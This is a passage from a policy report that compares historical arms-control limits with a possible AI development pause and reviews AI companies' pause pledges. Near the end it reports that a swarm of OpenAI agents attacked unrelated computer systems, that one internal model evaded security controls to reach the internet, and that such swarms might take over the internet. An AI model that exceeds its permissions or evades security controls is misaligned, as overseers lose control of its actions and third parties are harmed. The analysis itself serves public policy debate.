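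Kennedy planned one last attempt at the Geneva talks, according to Bundy's (1961) *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. He also wanted preparations for tests to be held no earlier than 1962. In August he told his National Security Council that the country "should clearly resume testing fairly soon" but that the United Nations was a serious problem (Bundy, 1961, *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*). Later that month officials exchanged memos about how he might announce the resumption. The United States might well have ended the moratorium itself within a year.

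### The Soviet decision

On July 10, 1961, Khrushchev summoned his nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that tests would resume that fall. Only Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, openly objected. He argued that new tests would gain little technically and would damage international security, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Khrushchev replied furiously that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. At the same meeting, someone proposed a 100-megaton bomb. Khrushchev seized on the idea, and Sakharov went on to lead the project.

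Sixteen days later, Khrushchev met McCloy. According to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he said that scientists and weapons designers were pressing him to test and that the Berlin crisis was strengthening their case, but that he had "been able to counter this for the time being." His account of resisting the pressure was misleading. He also denied that his country was testing in secret, and that denial may have been true, since neither side is known to have tested in secret during the moratorium.

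The Geneva talks continued while Soviet laboratories prepared to resume testing. Soviet negotiators had begun to demand that a "troika" of Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral officials run the inspection system, which would have given Moscow a veto. The American delegate made another proposal in late August.

Khrushchev had promised for months that he would not be the first to resume testing. On August 31, 1961 (still August 30 in Washington), the Soviet government announced that it would resume, claiming that the United States was about to start testing underground. It exploded the first bomb on September 1, and American sound sensors detected it almost at once.

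In this report's terms, the Soviet Union withdrew openly, with about a day's notice. It had prepared for the tests in secret but did not try to hide them.

### Which explanations the documents support

Berlin best explains why the Soviet Union resumed testing when it did. Khrushchev wanted to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' occupation rights in West Berlin, but the West refused to give them up. In the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that he had to either capitulate or demonstrate Soviet military power. Wellerstein also treats Berlin as the real trigger, and adds that Khrushchev wanted to look tough and thought Kennedy was weak.

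Part of Khrushchev's story doesn't fit the dates, however. He told Nehru that the West had answered his peace proposal with threats of war and an American mobilization. But he had told his scientists about the tests on July 10, and on July 26 he was still waiting to hear what Kennedy had said in a speech that the press expected to announce a mobilization. The mobilization may have strengthened his resolve, but it can't have caused the original decision.

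The documents also support the military explanation. The Soviet Union had conducted far fewer tests than the United States and had few missiles that could reach American territory. Khrushchev told McCloy that designers had accumulated many inventions during the moratorium and wanted to try them. American officials thought the Soviets wanted lighter warheads, weapons against incoming missiles and a trigger for a very large bomb. Sakharov's objection is evidence that the need was not urgent, but he was one scientist arguing against many colleagues.

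It is harder to judge how much pressure Khrushchev faced at home. Burr and Montford accept that the Soviet military was pushing him to break the moratorium, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that scientists and the military had pressured him. But he had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. At the July meeting, he announced the decision himself, and the only scientist known to have resisted it was shouted down.

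The French tests look more like a justification than a cause. Khrushchev complained about them to McCloy and Nehru, but he had tolerated them for more than a year. McCloy suspected that China, which wanted its own bomb, had pressed Moscow to put off a treaty. Khrushchev denied this, and the records don't settle the question.

Fear of secret American tests is the least supported explanation for the Soviet decision to resume testing. Khrushchev told McCloy that he did not know whether the United States would resume, but he did not accuse it of cheating. Suspicion of cheating mattered much more in Washington, where it strengthened the case for testing, but the Soviet Union resumed first.

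All of Khrushchev's explanations warrant some caution. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961) records him assuring Nehru on September 7 that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons, but the largest was 50.

### The American response and the 1963 treaty

On September 3 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, which each country would monitor with its own equipment. Two days later, after learning of a third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. "They had spit in our eye three times," he told his ambassador to the United Nations. The first American test took place on September 15 and yielded only 2.6 kilotons, although Kennedy had wanted it to be larger than the first Soviet one.

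The Soviet Union carried out at least 45 tests in 65 days. On October 30 it exploded the largest bomb in history, more than 3,300 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The UN General Assembly had appealed to Moscow three days earlier not to go ahead with the test. The bomb's designers had built a 100-megaton weapon, but Sakharov had them replace some of the uranium with lead, which halved the yield and greatly reduced the fallout.

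The series brought military gains. Time's contemporary report *The Atom The Grimmest Meeting* described a large improvement in explosive power per pound. But in December American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage, though they thought it could lose it in two or three years if it did not test in the atmosphere. Kennedy waited until April 1962 to start atmospheric tests, and by the end of that year the two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons since the moratorium ended.

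The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 renewed interest in a ban, but the dispute over inspections continued. Khrushchev would accept two or three a year. The United States asked for eight to ten and was privately willing to settle for five. By then, American research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than experts once thought, but the two sides still didn't agree on a number.

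In the summer of 1963 the three governments gave up on a complete ban and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call the treaty the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. It required no inspectors, because each side could detect the banned tests well enough from outside. Both sides remained free to test underground and did so routinely. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and both countries tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

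So the parties agreed to ban the tests they could already detect. Underground tests, which had caused the most suspicion, stayed legal. The ban ended most of the fallout but did much less to slow weapons development.

### What carries over to AI

The most important difference between the moratorium and an AI pause is that no single nuclear test was decisive. The United States knew about the first Soviet explosion almost immediately, and even dozens of tests did not erase the American lead. American experts thought it would take two to four years before Soviet testing, open or secret, could give Moscow superiority. In Gan's example of an AI pause, the equivalent period is 12 months or less. A secret AI advance might also produce no signal, and a rival that discovered it late might be unable to recover.

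A breach of the moratorium was very unlikely to end the contest, and the other side could respond, so in that respect the moratorium should have been easier to keep than an AI hold. It still failed, probably because the threat to resume testing didn't frighten the Soviet Union enough. A follower in AI could make the same calculation if a hold seemed to lock in the leader's advantage, though it might fear an AI race more than the Soviet Union feared a round of nuclear tests, because of the danger of losing control of AI.

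The decisive breach in 1961 was open, so better inspections weren't needed to detect it. Inspections mainly deter secret breaches and don't give a dissatisfied party a reason to stay. An agreement on inspections might still have helped indirectly, because the parties could then have signed a treaty, and a treaty with a notice period would have made leaving slower and more embarrassing.

World opinion restrained the American and Soviet governments for a time. American officials repeatedly put off testing because they didn't want the blame for going first, and Khrushchev told McCloy that he might benefit if the Americans began. Nehru told Khrushchev that the Soviet decision to resume testing had been a blow to the world public. This kind of pressure works only if people can see who broke the hold. A company or government that secretly trained a more capable model would avoid it, at least until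 someone found out.

The backlog of Soviet inventions is a closer parallel. The moratorium stopped tests but not design work, so untested ideas accumulated. An AI hold that limited large training runs but allowed research into better training methods would create a similar backlog. AI developers could also try many of their ideas in small experiments that outsiders couldn't detect, whereas weapons designers could do this only to a limited extent.

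### Staying ready to resume

The United States had let much of its testing capability decay. After 1958 it dismantled most of its testing facilities in Nevada and the Pacific, and from June 1960 until early 1961 the Nevada site had no budget for staying ready. In January 1961 officials asked for plans to carry out about six important underground tests at three to six months' notice. They stressed that nobody should think tests were imminent.

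The Soviet Union also benefited from equipment it had kept. Its scientists had about four months to build the giant bomb, and they saved time by using an enormous casing left over from a project the government had abandoned in 1958.

After this experience, Kennedy wanted to guard against test preparations as well as tests. According to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, he insisted in early 1962 that any agreement include inspections for signs of Soviet preparations. His own government would have found this rule hard to follow, because it was determined never to be caught unprepared again.

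The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the 1963 treaty in the Senate, supported it on conditions that included continued underground testing, better monitoring and the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Wellerstein describes one result of the need to stay ready to test. In case atmospheric testing resumed, a project prepared to drop a bomb so large that it would have hung partly outside a B-52.

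Such preparations can feed a security dilemma, but the 1963 treaty let both sides keep their laboratories working and their scientists together by testing underground. Alignment research and the operation of existing models could do the same for AI labs during a hold. But an AI lab may need much less time than a weapons laboratory to turn permitted work into a breakout. In Gan's model, even a short delay in restarting makes a hold harder to sustain, so a country that gave up its readiness to restart in order to reassure its rival would be taking a real risk.

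## Other arms limits that were broken, abandoned or kept

Other arms limits have failed in different ways from the 1958–1961 moratorium, and one has lasted more than thirty years without a treaty in force.

### Soviet biological weapons: a secret breach

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, so the United States gave up little by signing. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

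The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would transform biological weapons and that the country was behind in the field.

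Many people in the program also thought the United States was cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons program. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that American disinformation, passed through double agents, encouraged this belief. If so, American intelligence helped undermine a treaty that the United States was keeping. But the belief probably did more to justify the program than to cause it, since the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades and its military had its own reasons to continue.

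The first strong evidence of the breach came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the program. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, nearly twenty years after the expansion began.

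The United States and Britain pressed Moscow in private and arranged with it to visit each other's sites, but neither went back to making biological weapons. They could safely hold back because their nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. They therefore had little to lose by holding alone (S) and little to gain by racing (R).

### The INF Treaty: withdrawal over suspected cheating

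The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, after which each side relied mainly on its own intelligence.

Both countries came to resent a limit that didn't bind China. President Putin complained in 2007 that other countries near Russia were building such missiles. In 2017 the head of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member.

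In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometers. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said Russia first flew it well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but by Coats's account the two together gave Russia a banned weapon. An AI lab could similarly try to divide a forbidden project into permitted experiments.

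Russia displayed the missile in January 2019, but nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its casing. Russia had its own complaints, including that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. No neutral body could settle either dispute.

In February 2019, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which ended that August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometers. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles where the United States had not, but dropped the promise in August 2025.

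The Obama administration had made the same accusation and stayed in the treaty, so suspicion alone doesn't explain the timing of the withdrawal. By 2018 Russia had begun to deploy the missile, but the Trump administration also cared more about matching China. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for missiles the treaty had banned to the Philippines. If Russia had complied, the treaty might have lasted longer, but the United States would still have wanted missiles in Asia. A hold between the United States and China would face the same strain if a third country kept advancing.

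### Japan's navy: withdrawal over unequal terms

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons, or 60 percent as much, for Japan. Japanese planners wanted 70 percent, which they thought would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables and knew that Japan would accept 60 percent.

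Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan could not win a shipbuilding race against the much richer United States. The ratio also limited the United States. Many other officers saw it only as an insult, and their anger grew when a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended limits to smaller ships.

Prime Minister Hamaguchi had overruled the navy's general staff to get the London treaty. A gunman shot him in November 1930, and he died the next year. In 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai. The navy's leaders then forced out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties. Those admirals were the people best placed to explain why an unequal limit might still be good for Japan.

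Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, demanded equality at a new conference, and walked out in January 1936 when it didn't get it. The limits expired at the end of that year. Late in 1937 Japan began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. The old limit had been 35,000. Other navies knew Japan was building something but not how big it was. When they asked in 1938, Japan refused to say, so they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

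The United States responded slowly but on a huge scale. Congress authorized a 20 percent larger navy in 1938 and a further increase of about 70 percent in 1940. Japan was no longer bound by a ratio it disliked, but it fell further behind in the race that followed, as Kato had feared. The two years' notice gave Japan's rivals time to prepare but did not lead Japan to reconsider.

### Nuclear testing: a limit that lasted

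The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. All the major nuclear powers then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot take effect until nine more countries ratify it. These include the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Their testing moratoria are therefore voluntary promises, like the 1958 moratorium, but the current American one has lasted about twelve times as long.

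One reason is that the main parties found a substitute for testing. American laboratories use computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, which do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Russia relies on similar methods. Rusten (2026) notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the U.S. secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that the country does not need to test.

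The countries that have run the most nuclear tests also have the most to lose from new ones. An analysis from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Russian and 45 Chinese. If everyone resumed, China would probably learn the most, and the experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agree that American tests would give rivals a chance to catch up. In 1961 the Soviet Union, which was behind, could free itself to test by breaking the moratorium. China could do the same now, but it would take the blame, and the United States and Russia, which have more experience, would then be free to test too. Rusten thinks China is extremely unlikely to go first.

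The most useful tests are also hard to hide. The treaty's monitoring network already operates and can identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. According to a 2012 National Research Council study that the Hoover Institution cites, smaller tests of 1 to 100 tons could help a country check its designs and develop low-yield weapons. But a strategic weapon outside the country's past experience would probably take several explosions of many thousands of tons.

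The larger powers also kept their moratoria when other countries tested nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea did so six times between 2006 and 2017. The larger powers condemned these tests, but none of the three countries threatened to overtake them.

Since 1998, American presidents have kept the moratorium on nuclear tests largely by choice rather than legal obligation. The 1992 law that began the moratorium lifted the ban if a foreign state conducted a test, and India and Pakistan met that condition in 1998. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a defense bill would end the moratorium through the same exception, which was already in the 1992 law.

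### What followed the October 2025 instruction

The moratoria left open what counts as a test. The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard that forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Russia and China have never said which standard they follow. Since 2019 the State Department has accused Russia of not meeting the American standard and has raised doubts about China. The suspected tests might release only as much energy as a couple of kilograms of TNT, so remote sensors can't confirm or rule them out. If the accusations are true, Russia and China might be cheating or might be interpreting their promises more loosely.

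On October 29, 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would be "not nuclear explosions" but tests of a weapon's other parts, as Defense Daily's *Trump* reports. Putin asked officials for proposals on preparing to test, while his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did. In any case, the United States would need 36 months or more to resume contained nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025).

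The dispute sharpened in February 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. China called the charge an outright lie and a pretext for American tests. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, the State Department's arms control chief, as saying that the United States would "return to testing" at a level set by China or Russia. Yeaw left the timing to Trump.

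The evidence is thin. Yeaw cited one explosion, which a station in Kazakhstan had recorded at magnitude 2.75. The organization that runs the monitoring network found two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not tell what had caused them. A study of satellite images found no unusual activity at China's test site. Yeaw later estimated the yield at 10 tons, or more if China had muffled the blast in a cavity. A cavity that weakened the signal 50-fold, for example, would raise the estimate to 500 tons. The Hoover Institution points out that Yeaw may have had additional information, so the two accounts can both be honest.

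Supporters of nuclear testing think that the United States alone has kept to the testing moratorium. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that the moratorium froze American weapons while China used covert tests to improve its own. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes Senator Tom Cotton as saying that the CIA believes Russia and China have both conducted tests above zero yield. This is a serious claim about cheating, but it doesn't show that small tests produced China's gains, which could also have come from simulation and from its larger tests before 1996. According to the Hoover Institution, no American official has argued that the United States needs to test for technical reasons, and the official case has been entirely about equality.

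So far Russia and the United States have talked about nuclear tests and prepared for them, but have not carried any out. In September 2026 RT's *Захарова* (2026) quoted Russia's foreign ministry as saying that Russia still observed its moratorium and that Trump's order threatened it. Six days later the United States set off ordinary chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, said the experiment would help it detect muffled nuclear tests. A rival watching by satellite might have trouble telling such work from preparations for a nuclear test.

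Meanwhile Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the US was quietly discussing its doubts with China. In October CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cited a CNN report that in these talks the two countries had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first. Visits could help if inspectors brought neutron detectors, which can show whether an experiment produced a chain reaction.

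By mid-November 2026, more than a year after Trump's instruction, the United States had not announced a nuclear explosion. Russia's envoy in Vienna was still saying that Russia would respond if the United States tested, according to РИА Новости's *Россия примет меры при возобновления ядерных испытаний, заявил Ульянов* (2026). The moratorium on large tests has survived, though the American promise is weaker than before October 2025.

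### Comparing the four cases

| Limit | Verification | Value of a breach | Bystanders | Domestic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None | Large in Soviet eyes, never decisive | Minor | Soviet military and scientists wanted the weapons |
| INF missiles | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Moderate | China, very important | Weak in both governments by 2018 |
| Japanese navy | Ships hard to hide, their size easier | Large in the navy's eyes, negative in the end | Minor | Collapsed after 1930 |
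| Nuclear tests | Good for large tests, poor for tiny ones | Small for the US and Russia, larger for China | Three weaker states | Strong for decades, now weaker in Washington |

What the parties expected to gain by leaving explains which of the four limits lasted better than verification alone does. The test moratoria lasted where the strongest parties thought they would gain little by leaving. The other limits failed once an important party thought it would gain a lot. The INF Treaty failed even though it had the most intrusive inspections of the four, at least at first, and Japan left a treaty whose main terms other navies could check fairly well. Japan was wrong about how much it would gain, but the treaty ended anyway.

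This pattern is suggestive at most. The cases were chosen because they ended differently, so they can't be used to estimate how often limits fail. Even if each of the four features is simply present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. Historians also judge the value of a breach partly from what governments did, which makes it easy to find a high value wherever a limit failed. Other cases, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, might make payments to members look more important.

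Even a few cases can disprove a general claim. The Soviet program shows that one party's cheating does not always lead the others to cheat, and the test moratoria show that a limit can last for decades without a treaty in force. These cases offer little reassurance about an AI hold, because both outcomes depended on the other side being able to survive a breach.

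## Commercial pressure and the weakening of company pledges

Domestic politics weakened several arms limits. AI companies face another pressure, because a company that stops advancing while its rivals continue can lose the business it needs to survive.

A company that observes a hold on frontier capability can keep selling its existing models, but customers can switch once a rival offers a better one. Anthropic's revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. Customers who arrive that quickly can presumably leave as quickly, and the company would still have to pay for its chips and data centers.

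Investors may also lose patience. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, and the price dipped below that within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The shares were up about 8 percent on the morning Amodei announced a training delay, but this is weak evidence that investors will tolerate restraint because the delay was only a few weeks and other news may have moved the price.

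Employees could push a company to break a hold or to keep it. Some researchers would leave a lab that had stopped building the most capable models, while others choose a lab for its caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had won them over. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice.

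A company that falls behind may also lose political influence. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is mostly critical of Anthropic but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

### Does stopping alone make the world less safe?

Companies also give a less selfish reason to continue. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

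Whether Anthropic's argument is right depends on how rivals behave. Suppose a careful lab has an even chance of being first to build a dangerous system, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it is first and 20 percent if its rival is. The overall risk is then 15 percent. If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 20 percent, and the argument holds.

But with less competition, the rival might slow down and take more care. If that cut the rival's risk below 15 percent, the careful lab would make the world safer by stopping. Or the rival might stop too. If a joint stop lowered the risk to 5 percent, the careful lab should stop as long as the chance of the rival following was above one-third.

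The argument is much weaker if the two labs are about equally careful. If the careful lab's risk is 18 percent, continuing carries an overall risk of 19 percent, and a 7 percent chance that the rival would follow is enough to justify stopping.

So the argument works only if rivals are much less careful, wouldn't slow down and probably wouldn't follow. The evidence that they are much less careful is mixed. CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday use, but Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within months. To the extent that Anthropic has improved its rivals, letting them lead would be less dangerous.

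The argument also can't be right for every lab that uses it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If two labs each believe they are more careful than the other, at least one of them is wrong.

A leader in AI development could use its lead to pause for safety work and then continue. In Gan's simulation, this made the world much safer, but the leader was six months ahead of its only follower. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use, so the simulation is a better guide to an American pause than to a pause by one company.

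This question became a public dispute in the fall of 2026, after Scott Alexander criticized a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness." He still supports a global pause, but without one he wants careful companies to be free to build dangerous AI before anyone else, work on its safety, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan to win the race, since in both cases a group decides that it is the good side and accelerates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

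Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle position. One lab would stop its frontier training, on terms that suited its own organization, and move its staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if the other labs didn't follow.

This seems to answer much of Anthropic's argument, because the lab would risk only a limited part of its lead to find out whether its rivals would follow. But it would be hard to decide when the test had failed. Irving himself notes that conditional pauses require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, which companies rarely do.

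### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of AI capability to levels of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The company later described this as a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same.

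Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in the announcement was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

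Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined the remaining safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Critics said Anthropic had broken a commitment, and their case is strongest on the last reason. A company that can't secure a model well enough can still decline to train it, which was the purpose of the original promise. Anthropic dropped the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been most expensive.

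Anthropic replies that it had always described the policy as a living document. It changed the terms openly and explained why. It also said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals went on. By that account, Anthropic withdrew from its pledge without first violating it, though the difference may not matter much to anyone who had relied on the pledge.

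The remaining promises are conditional and appear in Appendix A. The main ones apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
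| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor is close and careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

Appendix A has no entry for the last situation, the one Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Under a separate clause, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but would not necessarily delay anything.

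The second promise is fragile because it applies only if Anthropic finds strong evidence that every competitor is careful. If there were five competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of finding that evidence for each, there would be only about a 33 percent chance that the promise applied.

In a trust dilemma, it makes sense to promise restraint on condition that others show it too. But if every lab makes the same promise and none can verify the others' safeguards, they may all keep racing without breaking their promises.

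Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times since February. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. In April, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases Appendix A doesn't cover, but this wording doesn't oblige it to pause.

The definition of a highly capable model has changed more. In February, a model had to be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had dramatically accelerated, probably because of automated research. The second test requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

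This detail could soon matter because METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they otherwise would. That is close to the first half of the test, but Anthropic says it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Anthropic can also change these terms again. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's mission. The company has to publish each new version and list the differences, so outsiders will at least know when it has removed a promise.

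### OpenAI's two clauses about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which now allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

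These conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but they depend on how accurately each lab judges the others. Suppose two labs with such conditions each underestimate the other's safeguards by 10 percent, and they take turns relaxing their own to just above that estimate. After five adjustments, safeguards that began at 100 would be at about 59, and each lab would believe it had stayed ahead of the other throughout.

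OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company said it would work out the details case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

OpenAI's promise to hold when a rival is ahead addresses the follower's temptation to gamble. But OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic, and it would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and safe enough to trigger the promise. It would also have to decide when admitting it was behind would most damage its business.

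### The turn toward joint restraint

The companies' leaders changed their public position quickly in 2026. In January, Amodei had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or substantially slowing AI was untenable because other companies or authoritarian countries would carry on.

In June, Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead reports that the company wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The labs would have to be able to check on each other and agree on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes.

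In the July statement, AI company employees including Amodei and Pachocki argued that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone, according to The AI Daily Brief. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but they didn't promise to slow down themselves.

Pachocki and Amodei each published an essay on the subject in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

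He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

The response was unusually friendly. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But evaluators don't slow development themselves. They can only check whether companies keep to a limit, and the companies have yet to agree on one.

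There was also reason to be suspicious of Amodei's call for a slower race. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning commercially and preparing to sell shares when he made it. A slowdown can protect a leader's position even if the leader proposes it sincerely, and a company that is behind has reason to ask for better terms.

Amodei's sequel, published on November 30, went further on speed limits but rejected a stop. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if its competitors did. Amodei may have meant only a pause that others didn't join. Still, a rival deciding whether to pause could reasonably doubt that Anthropic would follow.

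| 2026 | What the company committed to | What it asked for or said it might do |
|---|---|---|
| June: Anthropic | Nothing | Might slow or pause if others verifiably did |
| July: employee statement | Nothing | US support for tools to pace AI |
| September: Amodei | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Limits agreed among companies, then among governments |
| November: Amodei | A 14-day wait before new models help build their successors | A law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days at first |

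OpenAI's proposal for capability limits, published the same day as Amodei's sequel, was also a request for common rules and did not bind the company.

### Whether any lab has slowed down

Both companies have delayed some work. Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It says that no incident prompted the decision and that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

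OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its internal models evaded security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

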